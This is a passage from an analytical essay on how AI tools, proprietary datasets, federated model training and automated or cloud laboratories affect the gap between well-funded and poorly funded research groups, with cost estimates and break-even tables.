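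EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's main evidence that the programme works. Participants estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. They were judging their own speed, with no comparison group, and had applied for the tool because they expected it to help. The lottery would have allowed a much better test. OpenAI could have compared the papers and grants of winners with those of eligible applicants who lost, and checked whether winners at less wealthy universities gained more.

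#### Other companies' offers

OpenAI also gives credits for its programming interface through its Researcher Access Program, according to R&D World. Anthropic and Google have concentrated on credits of this kind. Anthropic opened its AI for Science programme in May 2025, offering accepted researchers up to 20,000 dollars in credits over six months, with a focus on biology and the life sciences. Google's cloud division has offered research credits of up to 5,000 dollars to academic staff and 1,000 dollars to doctoral students.

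Credits suit a different kind of user from a free ChatGPT account. Twenty thousand dollars in credits would pay for about 1,900 of the cached 100-step runs described above, so a small group could work almost like a rich one for half a year. But applicants have to propose a project, know how to program, and wait for a decision. A free chat account is much easier to get and use, though it is much less useful for running agents in bulk.

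#### What happens when the offer ends

The usual objection to all these programmes is that the company can end them. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that free accounts for a few researchers in a department may lead their colleagues to buy subscriptions or build software on OpenAI's paid services. This is an ordinary sales strategy that software companies have used with universities for decades. The programmes will therefore probably last only as long as they help the business. When they end, recipients who have built their work around a tool will have to find the money to keep using it or rebuild their methods.

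Terms can change quickly. OpenAI's own programme went from the Pro plan to Plus in less than four months. The June shutdown shows that a company may be unable to keep its promises even if it wants to. A paying university has a contract, which gives it some protection against changes in company policy but none against export controls.

Rich laboratories face the same risks but can absorb them more easily. If a free year ends, a group with a million-dollar budget pays 240 or 2,400 dollars a person and carries on. For a group with 50,000 dollars and five members, five Pro accounts would take 24% of the budget. A small group can protect itself by designing its methods so that it can switch models, and by keeping a downloaded open-weight model in reserve. Open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but no company or government can remotely switch off a downloaded copy.

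## Datasets that only some laboratories hold

A laboratory that has GPUs and a good model may still lack the data to train it on. Some of the best scientific data are free to download, including the protein structures used to train AlphaFold. But drug companies keep large collections to themselves, governments restrict access to confidential records, and publishers charge for journal articles.

### How data can produce more data

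Suppose a drug company has tested thousands of molecules that nobody else has tested. It trains a model on the results, and the model is more accurate than one trained on public data at predicting which new molecules will work, so the company's chemists test better candidates. Every test, successful or not, adds to the company's private data, which it uses to train the next model. A competitor that starts later has less data and a less accurate model, so more of its tests fail.

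*AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on AI in the drug industry, reports that companies increasingly reason this way. One person in the industry said people used to think they could leave the experiments to others and just use the data. This approach failed because anyone can download public data, papers and patents often contradict each other, and results from different methods aren't comparable. Journals also publish more successes than failures, and a model needs both.

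But the laboratory still has to run the experiments, however well the model chooses them. The biotech company Recursion can run 2.2 million automated experiments a week, but tests of what a molecule does still need people. 虎嗅网 puts the output of those tests at about 300 samples a day. Exclusive data therefore tend to grow by a steady amount each year.

This affects how long a lead lasts. Suppose company A starts with 10,000 test results and adds 2,000 a year, while company B starts with 1,000 and adds 1,000 a year. Suppose also that ten times as much data doubles the share of tests that succeed.

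| | A's results | B's results | A's data divided by B's | A's success rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| After ten years of steady testing | 30,000 | 11,000 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| After ten years, if A's yearly additions grow by 30% a year | 95,000 | 11,000 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| The same, if both can also use 50,000 public results | 145,000 | 61,000 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

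If two companies keep testing at the same pace, one company's head start in data matters less every year. The leading company stays far ahead only if its better results bring in money for more tests. Even then, a large public dataset removes most of the advantage if its results are as useful as the company's own.

The loop also weakens if extra data stop improving the model. *Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab* (2026), an industry newsletter, describes how biologists trained models of single cells on collections that grew from one million cells to more than a hundred million, because scale had worked for language models. DenAdel and colleagues (2026) used 22.2 million cells to test whether scale also helps models of cells, and the newsletter presents their study as a warning that more data doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge.

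Exclusive datasets may also be smaller than outsiders imagine. According to 虎嗅网, a June 2026 hack of the drug company Novo Nordisk involved 700,000 files, but only about 407 megabytes were proprietary biochemical data for training models. File size is a poor measure of value because test results take up little space, but a public project could plausibly collect that much data.

### Protein structures in public and in company archives

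Most modern drugs work by binding to a protein, and a molecule that does this is called a ligand. Chemists who want to improve a drug need to know where on the protein it sits. They usually find out by growing crystals of the drug and protein together and measuring how X-rays scatter off them. Newer protein models, called co-folding models, are designed to predict the combined structure without the experiment.

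These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive of protein structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* counts more than 240,000 structures in it, of which only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have solved many more structures of this kind for their own projects. 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026) cites an industry estimate that their combined archives may be larger than the whole PDB.

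On a popular public test, the best co-folding models put more than 75% of ligands in the right place, but they do much worse on proteins and drugs that differ from the public examples. Boltz-2, one of the strongest public models, scored only 36.5% on structures that companies had kept private. In October 2025, a team at the University of Basel found that physically important changes to the inputs of such models barely affected their predictions, which suggests that the models had partly memorised their training examples instead of learning the underlying physics. Such models need training examples close to the problem they are used on, which companies have.

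### Training a shared model without sharing the data

Drug companies do not want to give their structures to competitors, so five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) used federated training, which sends the model to the data. Apheris, a Berlin company, ran the project. The project started from OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 from Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University.

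Each company receives a copy of the model and trains it for a few steps on its own structures, inside its own computer system. It then sends the changed parameters, but none of the structures, to a central server. The server averages the five versions and sends the result back, and the companies start the next round from there. If company $k$ ends round $t$ with parameters $\theta_k^{(t)}$, the next shared model is

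$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \, \theta_k^{(t)}$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and determine how much each company's version counts.

The method takes a good deal of work, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. The companies had prepared their structures in different ways and had to agree on one format without looking at each other's files. Each had to approve the software under its own security rules. The server also has to wait for the slowest participant in every round, so a company that takes 24 seconds longer than the others delays everyone by 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

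The five companies trained on 20,167 private structures and tested the model on another 1,056 that they had held back. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after, and 网易 adds those for Boltz-2:

| Model | Accurate contact area between protein and ligand | Ligand in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
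| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The federated model also beat every model that a single company had trained on its own data. To check whether newer public data explained the gain, the team trained a control model on all public structures up to November 2025 and no private ones, and it did clearly worse.

This is good evidence that private data help with the kinds of problems the companies work on, but weaker evidence that they help with other problems. The test structures came from the companies' drug projects, and the team had not tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest competing systems. A group that studies a parasite protein no drug company has worked on may gain much less. Federated training doesn't guarantee a large gain either. In an earlier project, MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained a simpler model together from 2019 to 2022, and people in the industry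 generally thought the improvement was small.

The companies also tried to extract secrets from the finished model and found no usable leak. An attacker could at most confirm that a particular molecule was in the training data, and would need its full 3D structure to do so.

#### Who may join

Nine large drug companies belong to the network. Those that take part in a project receive the resulting model and own its parameters. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, which quotes a report in Nature, mentions no plans to give the model to anyone outside the network. A university group would be unlikely to qualify, because each company contributed several thousand structures and 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for nearly a month.

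Academics built the open model that the companies started from, and public money paid for much of the PDB. The companies have contributed a little in return, since Apheris fixed a fault in the open-source software that coordinates the training, but only the members have the best model. In their next project, with AstraZeneca in place of Astex and Takeda, the companies aim to predict how strongly molecules bind.

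Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform, launched in September 2025, gives eligible small biotech companies free use of 18 models trained on proprietary data worth a billion dollars. In return, they must contribute their own data. This narrows the gap between Lilly and a start-up, but it also improves Lilly's models, and groups with no data to contribute cannot use the platform.

### Whether public data can catch up

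A public dataset can reduce the companies' advantage without matching everything in their archives. OpenBind, a British-led project with government funding, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands within five years. Even a tenth of that would be about two and a half times as many structures as the five companies trained on.

OpenBind has a long way to go. Its first release, in May 2026, covers 699 compounds that bind to one virus protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). That is one of the largest public datasets for a single protein, but a model probably learns less from hundreds of similar molecules on the same protein than from the same number spread across many proteins. LIGAND-AI, a partnership of 18 organisations led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics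 Consortium, plans to cover thousands of human proteins and to publish its data too, according to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*. Pfizer's involvement suggests that not all drug companies think it's best to keep this kind of data secret.

Better methods could also make private data less important, but companies can keep their methods secret too. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, says its unpublished system predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by the Isomorphic system's predictions for molecules very different from its training data, and inferred that the company had done something new.

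General models may be another way around the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding on five targets. If a general model can do this well, a small laboratory could pay per token to use one instead of spending decades on crystallography. It would still have to test the designs, and it would depend on the company that sells the model.

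### Papers behind paywalls

AI tools that review the literature work best with full papers, because abstracts leave out most of the methods and numbers. Many papers are still behind paywalls.

European copyright law gives universities a right to copy papers in bulk for text and data mining, and publishers can't remove it by contract. But the right covers only works the university can already read lawfully. For a paywalled journal, this usually means a subscription, so a university that can't afford one usually can't mine the journal.

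AI companies can buy access to academic publishers' content. In May 2024, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial payment of more than 10 million dollars. Wiley, another large publisher, reported 23 million dollars from a similar deal that year. Almost no research group could afford such sums, which are small for a technology company.

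Publishers restrict access differently from drug companies. They make more money by selling the same articles to several customers, and Informa's deal was non-exclusive. Some of the benefit also reaches poorer laboratories, because a model trained on paywalled papers may answer questions about them for anyone with a 20-dollar subscription. However, a chemist whose university subscribes to the journal can check in the paper whether a reaction really ran at 60 degrees, while one without access has to trust the model or ask the authors for a copy.

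Paywalls probably matter less than private experimental data, and they are easier to remove. If funders require free publication, new papers are available to everyone, including small groups that build their own search tools.

### What happened when data became easier to get

The best evidence on whether open data help poorer researchers comes from satellite images. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985, the US government handed Landsat to a private operator, which charged 4,400 dollars an image and prohibited sharing. In 1995, the government took it back, cut the price to 2,500 dollars and let scientists share images for free. A study of changes in three places needs at least six images, so its cost fell from 26,400 to 15,000 dollars, or less if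 a colleague already had some of the images.

Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 papers that used Landsat and identified the part of the Earth each one studied. The number of papers rose quickly after 1995, but environmental science was growing anyway, so they compared places to isolate the effect of the lower price. Landsat divides the Earth into blocks about 115 miles on each side, and because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many more good images in 1985 than others. The lower price should have had the most effect on research about blocks with more images to buy. After 1995, the number of papers about these blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. The result held when they left out China, where science was expanding quickly, and when they compared Landsat papers with other research in the earth and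 environmental sciences.

Poorer researchers gained more. Publications grew faster at universities ranked 50 to 200 in the world than at those in the top 50, and faster outside high-income countries than in them. Newcomers' papers covered 3,982 places that no Landsat paper had studied before, compared with 1,965 for earlier users' papers, partly because newcomers wrote more papers. Newcomers also tended to study places closer to home. One Chinese team, for example, used the images to study a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan.

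This is strong evidence that cheaper data can narrow a gap, but it is limited evidence about the poorest universities, because comparing the top 50 with the next 150 leaves out most of the world's institutions. At 2,500 dollars each, the images were also still expensive. Landsat images became free only in 2008, after the study period, so the right to share them may have mattered as much as the price.

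Data on people and businesses are harder to make public. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as individual companies' survey answers, in secure research data centres. The bureau opened these centres in different places over many years, so Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, could study what happened to economists when one opened near them. These economists used confidential data more and published more policy-relevant articles in top journals. Part of the effect came from colleagues who didn't use the data themselves but took up the topics and methods of those who did.

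The gains from the Census centres seem to have gone mostly to people who were already doing well. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, find that the users are mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions. The contrast with Landsat makes sense, because after 1995 anybody with an image could pass it to a colleague in another country, while a Census user still needs an approved project and a centre within reach, and can't share the records. A new centre helps the economists around it, so if most centres open near strong universities, they may widen the gap.

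### Data that need a large computer

Landsat in the 1990s may be a poor guide to datasets for training AI. An author who studied three places needed about six images. If the five drug companies published their 20,167 structures, a group would still need 80 H100 GPUs for about a month to repeat the training, or four H100s for about 20 months.

But most groups wouldn't need to repeat the training. One well-equipped laboratory could train the model and publish the parameters, and everyone else could run it, much as biologists look up AlphaFold's predictions without training anything. The Landsat result should therefore apply reasonably well when somebody does the training once and shares the output, but poorly when every research question needs its own large run, as when a group wants to train a new kind of model on the raw data. Laboratories that already have GPUs to spare then benefit most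 from opening the data.

Unequal access to data has become less of a problem in satellite research. In *Open All of the Satellite Imagery Archives*, Morrison writes that hardly anyone he knows still downloads Landsat images. For large studies, people send their programs to the servers where the images are stored, such as Microsoft's Planetary Computer. A group without a large disk can then study a whole continent, as long as the host keeps offering the service on terms the group can afford.

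Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, describes the same approach in neuroscience, where cloud platforms that package brain data with tested analysis programs and computing power have allowed more people to do this kind of research. Ghosh also explains that publishing files is often not enough, because laboratories record data in different formats, shared standards take time to learn, and adoption stalls when nobody pays for upkeep and user support. A large group can give this work to a data engineer, but in a small group it usually falls to a doctoral student who has never done it before.

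Radiant Earth's *Democratizing Open Machine Learning Technologies for Earth Observation* (2022) rejects the common belief that making data open is the same as democratising them. Nagaraj and colleagues also cite life sciences research in which access alone wasn't always enough, and prior experience and resources mattered too. This evidence fits cases A and B from earlier. Landsat helped researchers who had the skills and the questions but couldn't pay for the images. Opening a dataset does little for a group that also lacks the necessary computer and someone who knows how to use it.

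### Reasons to keep data closed

The strongest reason to keep some data closed is privacy. Companies answer Census surveys, and patients agree to brain scans, partly because they expect the details to stay confidential. Removing names gives limited protection, since a rare disease and a postcode can be enough to identify somebody. If people stop trusting that their details will stay confidential, they will give worse data or none, which hurts poor laboratories as well as rich ones.

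Laboratories can work together without sharing their raw data, though. In ENIGMA, a brain-imaging network, dozens of sites run the same analysis on their own scans and combine only the results, so a small hospital can take part without sending its patients' scans anywhere. According to Ghosh, every study requires a lot of manual coordination. This approach may suit poorer laboratories better than the drug companies' does, because combining statistics takes far less computing than training a shared model.

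Companies argue that they wouldn't collect the data if they had to give them away. This is plausible for drug research, because competitors could use a structure from an active project to learn which protein a company is working on and how its molecule fits, and a patent may depend on keeping that secret. The argument is much weaker for a project the company abandoned ten years ago. Releasing such structures after a fixed delay would do companies little harm and would give public models the type of example they most lack.

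The argument looks even weaker for satellite archives. Morrison points out that most users of old images aren't willing to pay for them, so a company that restricts access to its archive earns little from it. Rufin, Meyfroidt, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) have called for companies to open their satellite archives to researchers.

Communities also have a claim on data about themselves. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral origins, though the donors hadn't knowingly agreed to this. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Under the later CARE principles for Indigenous data, communities should benefit from data about them and have authority over how it is used.

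Poor laboratories that collect their own data face a similar problem. A group in Malawi might spend three years sampling malaria parasites and publish the sequences on the day it finishes. A rich laboratory with AI agents could then analyse them within a week, before the group had finished the first draft of its paper. Immediate release would widen the gap here, while a year of exclusive use would protect the poorer group. To protect such laboratories, GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus genomes, lets registered users see sequences at once but requires them to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and to try to collaborate with those laboratories.

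## Instruments and automated laboratories

A group that can't get the data it needs from others has to produce its own, and in most natural sciences that takes instruments. A few laboratories are now self-driving, with robots that run experiments day and night. Whether other laboratories fall behind depends on how scarce experiments become once ideas are easy to generate, and on what it costs a poorer group to rent, build or borrow such machines.

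### One cycle at the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California bakes powders into inorganic materials, mainly for batteries and energy storage. Each project targets a compound that calculations predict to be stable but that the main database of known crystals doesn't list.

The software then proposes a recipe. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reports that the software draws on about 100,000 published recipes and can choose from some 200 starting powders. Robot arms weigh the powders, mix them with a solvent and load them into a furnace. While one batch bakes, the robots weigh out the next.

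Once the powder has baked, a machine shines X-rays at it. Each kind of crystal scatters X-rays in a distinctive pattern of peaks, and an algorithm uses this pattern to estimate which compounds the powder contains and whether the target is among them. If it isn't, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again. The team also records the failures.

Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) gave the A-Lab's throughput as 100 to 200 samples a day, 50 to 100 times what a person can manage. Early output was much lower, at about 3,500 samples over a year and a half, or about six a day, according to *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024). The team was still adding equipment and fixing faults, so this is probably a poor guide to the laboratory's output today. The cost of a sample depends heavily on keeping the machines busy. Popular Science puts the price of the A-Lab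 at 2 million dollars. Spread over five years, that is about 170 dollars a sample at the early rate and less than 6 dollars at 200 samples a day, not including salaries, powders and electricity.

The A-Lab also needed people. Yan Zeng, a staff scientist, and ten students and postdocs spent about a year building it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the fake finger the team had to rig up so that the robots could press the start button on one machine. If a rack jams at night, when nobody is in the room, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix it.

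### The dispute over new materials

In November 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. A few months later, chemists at Princeton and University College London reviewed all 43 products that the team claimed, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

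Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that the predicted crystals give each element its own places, whereas in real crystals two similar elements often share the same places at random, much as sodium and potassium can mix in a salt crystal in any proportion. They think two thirds of the claimed successes were probably mixed crystals that chemists already knew. If two elements scatter X-rays about equally, nobody can distinguish the ordered crystal from the mixed one by the X-ray pattern alone. They also argue that somebody has to check both whether a pattern fits the target and whether a mixture of known compounds would fit it just as well, and they found that the automated analysis often got this wrong.

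The A-Lab's team gave up the claim of discovery but defended most of its reported syntheses. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, a success rate of 63% instead of 71%.

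Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis, so it is reasonable to believe that the robots usually made what they were supposed to make. Leeman and colleagues found the problems without robots, using the published X-ray patterns and a thorough knowledge of crystals. A chemist at a poor university who has that knowledge could do the same work, as long as automated laboratories publish their raw measurements.

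### Untested ideas

Ideas for new materials already far outnumber the experiments to test them. According to Leeman and colleagues, Google DeepMind's GNoME database contains up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. The A-Lab would need 30 years to try each of them once at 200 samples a day, and more than 900 years at the pace Fei and colleagues recorded. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automated synthesis has not yet changed the overall rate of discovery much.

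*Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 report from Google DeepMind, argues that testing hypotheses will soon be the bottleneck across science. AI agents have made it easy to come up with hypotheses and search for the most promising version of each, but not to test whether they are true. Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. In other fields, experiments remain slow even when robots do the pipetting, because cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish.

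The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Before publishing the result, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, with the right one ranked first. Penadés could recognise it at once because his team had already done the experiments. A group without those results would have needed a lot of laboratory work to test the five explanations.

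Google DeepMind stands to benefit from this argument. Its Co-Scientist and GNoME tools become more useful if governments pay for the laboratories that test their output, and the report also asks governments to fund scientists' access to AI agents. The company has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some outside scientists to test its agents' hypotheses. But *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which doesn't come from the company, describes the same backlog in materials science, so the problem is real in at least that field.

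The backlog may be less valuable than it looks. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful at once. A laboratory that can't test thousands of weak ideas hasn't lost much. Andrew Beam, of the AI company Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", because they tend to connect areas of a field that nobody had connected before. Lila sells scientific reasoning, so Beam has an interest too. If he is right, a small group with a good AI agent and a few well-chosen experiments could do very well.

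Beam's argument probably holds only for some questions. Penadés's problem needed one good idea and a series of careful experiments. Finding the best of thousands of similar molecules takes thousands of measurements. For that work, a laboratory without robots is in much the same position as the poor laboratory in case B, whose new analysis tool was useless because the laboratory had no capacity for extra experiments.

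### Buying the equipment

A robot that only moves liquids between small containers is fairly cheap by laboratory standards. *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling* (Ayeche, Sid and colleagues, 2026) lists the Opentrons OT-2, a common model in universities, at about 20,000 dollars with one pipette, and machines from Tecan or Hamilton, which are more common in industry, at 50,000 or more. Prices have not been falling. A 2024 review put the OT-2's starting price at about 7,500 dollars, and the robot now costs 15,950 without pipettes.

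Systems that run whole experiments cost much more. The Innovative Genomics Institute, a gene-editing centre in California, has a $1-million system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. Scientific American reports that one automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. Even two salaries are a large expense for a small group, and automation engineers can usually earn more in industry.

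Groups that own a robot can change the protocol whenever they like and get results as soon as it finishes. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, thinks the speed affects the quality of the science, because people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question. The main risk of owning a robot is that it will stand idle, which makes it a bad investment for a group whose only programmer graduates a year after it arrives.

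### Renting time in a cloud laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks runs a cloud laboratory with more than 70 instruments. A scientist can describe a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent checks whether the machines can run it and gives a price.

Ginkgo Bioworks charges 149 dollars a sample to produce a small designed protein, purify it and measure the yield, with results in 7 to 11 days. A simpler test of whether a designed protein forms at all costs 39 dollars, according to Open Enzyme's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* (2026), a potential customer's notes on a conversation with the company's pricing agent. Almost any funded group could afford an experiment at these prices. Running the simpler test on ten designed proteins would cost 390 dollars, and the group would not need to buy a robot.

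*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the GPT-5 protein experiments at Ginkgo lowered the cost of production and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. The experiments took more than 36,000 reactions, which would cost about 1.4 million dollars at 39 dollars each. A bulk order of tiny reactions would surely be cheaper, but probably still too expensive for most university groups.

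Other companies have sold subscriptions. A sample quote from 2020, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Price Quote*, lists a price for a start-up of 30,295 dollars a month for three user licences and up to two experiments at a time, plus 12,500 dollars for training, or about 376,000 dollars in the first year. In *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab*, the company claims that a paper costs 107,600 dollars in its laboratory and 146,300 in a traditional one, and that a scientist there publishes one paper a year. At the quoted price, three scientists publishing one paper each would pay about 121,000 dollars a paper for the subscription, before salaries. University customers may pay less, but the saving is a vendor's estimate, and a poor laboratory shouldn't plan around it.

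Customers of cloud laboratories don't need to know how to maintain a robot, but they need to write a protocol that works without a person adjusting it during the run. They are also limited to what the machines can do, and many fields have no cloud laboratory. The wait for results matters when experiments build on each other. Six rounds at 7 to 11 days each take six to nine weeks, while a laboratory that owns its robot and can finish a round overnight needs about a week.

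### Building a cheap version

A cheap version of an expensive automated system is sometimes called a frugal twin. *Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science* (Lo, Baird and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 of them, at prices from 50 to 30,000 dollars, with a median of 1,000 dollars. Nine are for teaching, such as machines that mix colours or titrate an acid, so the list overstates how much research a group can do for that money.

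Ayeche and colleagues built RAINBOT, a machine that copies the basic functions of an OT-2 for 1,400 dollars. They replaced the printing head of a consumer 3D printer with an ordinary laboratory pipette and measured colours with a smartphone. RAINBOT works at about a quarter of the OT-2's speed, and the volumes it delivered were on average within 2% of the intended amount.

They tested it by having it match target colours with food dye and water. The software had 146 possible recipes to choose from, and after 24 attempts its best match for a grass green differed from the target by 1.6 on the standard scale of colour difference. Demanding textile work allows about 1.5. But when the robot prepared the target's own recipe again, the result differed from the original by 3.6. Repeated images of a single batch of colours, in the same ten wells, differed by an average of 2.8 to 3.6 in the evening,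 and by 4.2 to 5.0 for blue and orange in daylight. Better software wouldn't have helped this machine much, because the main limit was how consistently it prepared and measured the colours.

*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex, a system built at the University of Amsterdam that finds good conditions for chemical reactions, such as the concentrations and the strength of the light. It costs about 5,000 dollars, while its predecessor cost 50,000 without the main measuring instrument. Pilon and colleagues present the cheaper design as a response to the Matthew effect, because they worry that expensive self-driving laboratories will keep widening the lead of well-funded groups.

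RoboChem-Flex chooses experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which works the same way on a cheap robot as on an expensive one. A statistical model predicts the result $\mu(x)$ of every set of conditions $x$ that nobody has tried, along with its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common rule is to run the experiment with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \beta \, \sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the software values learning something new. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60% with an uncertainty of 2 points for conditions A, and 50% with an uncertainty of 15 points for conditions B. At $\beta = 0.5$ the scores are 61 and 57.5, so the robot tries A. At $\beta = 1$ they are 62 and 65, so it tries B. After each result, the software updates the model and calculates the scores again. In one of Pilon and colleagues' tests, the software raised $\beta$ whenever three experiments in a row gave similar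 yields, so that it wouldn't get stuck.

That test began with 15 experiments spread across the possible conditions. After 13 more, the system had found conditions that gave a 71% yield in two minutes. Chemists had previously reported yields of 71% in five hours and 64% in three minutes. Pilon and colleagues then repeated the reaction at a larger scale and got 70%.

The 5,000 dollars do not cover the instruments that measure the results. The University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026) explains that integrating these instruments into the automated system can cost far more than the robot, so the group designed a cheap module that collects samples for a person to carry to a shared instrument. According to Lo and colleagues, a small nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which helps chemists work out the structure of a molecule, costs at least 40,000 dollars. Better instruments for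 identifying unknown compounds can cost hundreds of thousands, and no alternative exists for under 10,000. A cheap robot therefore helps most in a department that already has good instruments.

Building also takes time and skill. RoboChem-Flex has a graphical interface for people who can't program, but somebody still has to print the parts, wire the electronics and find the leaks. The University of Toronto's *With AI and robotics, U of T students build 'self-driving' lab* describes a system that cost less than 500 dollars. One of the students who built it worked on it throughout his undergraduate degree. Groups that copy a published design can skip most of that work, but nearly all the evidence on these systems comes from their inventors. A better test would be to give the instructions to 20 chemistry groups with no robotics experience and count how many have a working machine a year later.

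### When owning becomes cheaper than renting

Owning has a fixed yearly cost, while renting costs the same for every sample. Let $K$ be the price of the robot, $L$ the number of years it lasts, $U$ its yearly upkeep and $W$ the yearly cost of the staff who run it. If a rented sample costs $p$ and the laboratory's own materials cost $c$ a sample, owning becomes cheaper above

$$n^* = \frac{K/L + U + W}{p - c}$$

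samples a year.

The following figures use Ginkgo's prices and the robot prices above. The other inputs are assumptions. The robot lasts five years, upkeep costs 10% of its price each year, and materials cost 19 dollars per sample for the simple test and 49 dollars for the full one. Each sample the laboratory runs itself therefore saves 20 dollars on the simple test or 100 dollars on the full one. In the columns with a technician, the laboratory pays a quarter of the technician's annual cost of 80,000 dollars. In the others, a student runs the robot at no extra cost.

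| Robot | Simple test, student | Simple test, technician | Full test, student | Full test, technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted 3D printer, $1,400 | 21 | 1,021 | 4 | 204 |
| OT-2, $20,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 60 | 260 |
| Industrial robot, $50,000 | 750 | 1,750 | 150 | 350 |

The OT-2 with a technician, for example, has a fixed cost of 4,000 + 2,000 + 20,000 = 26,000 dollars a year. If it saves 100 dollars per sample, it breaks even at 260 samples a year, or about five a week.

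Staffing affects the break-even point more than the price of the robot does. Once a laboratory pays for a quarter of a technician's time, replacing the 1,400-dollar printer with a 50,000-dollar machine raises the break-even point for the full test from 204 samples to 350. The student columns look very attractive partly because they count a student's time as free. A student who spends a day a week looking after a printer has a day less for research, and a small group has fewer students to spare.

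The table also assumes that the laboratory already has incubators and the instruments to measure the result. If it had to buy a 300,000-dollar instrument on the same terms, it would have to run another 900 full tests a year to break even. The margin is an assumption too. If the group's own materials cost 99 dollars instead of 49, all the break-even points for the full test would double.

Renting time in a cloud laboratory is the better choice for a group that needs a few dozen samples a year and has no spare staff, which may well describe most poor laboratories. It lets small groups run experiments they couldn't run before. But a rich group with steady work for its robots gets nearly three times as many experiments for its money. At 5,000 full tests a year, an OT-2 and its technician would cost about 54 dollars a sample, materials included, compared with 149 for renting.

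### Public plans for shared laboratories

Public laboratories could let small groups pay the same price per sample as large ones. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated facilities. In December 2025, as part of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. The NSF's $100 million would buy only two systems at that price, or 50 A-Labs, not counting the cost of staff.

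A network also needs common standards, or a protocol written for one site won't run at another. Scientific American reports that Erwin Gianchandani's team at the NSF is trying to set them for hardware, software and data. The funding comes while the US government is cutting or constraining many other areas of research. A chemist who gains access to a shared robot but loses the grant that paid for a doctoral student may end up running fewer experiments.

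The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. It had launched a call for ideas on automated laboratories by July 2026, and it already hosts the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind recommends that governments build central capacity and run it like the US Department of Energy's user facilities, which outside scientists can apply to use.

### How shared instruments allocate their time

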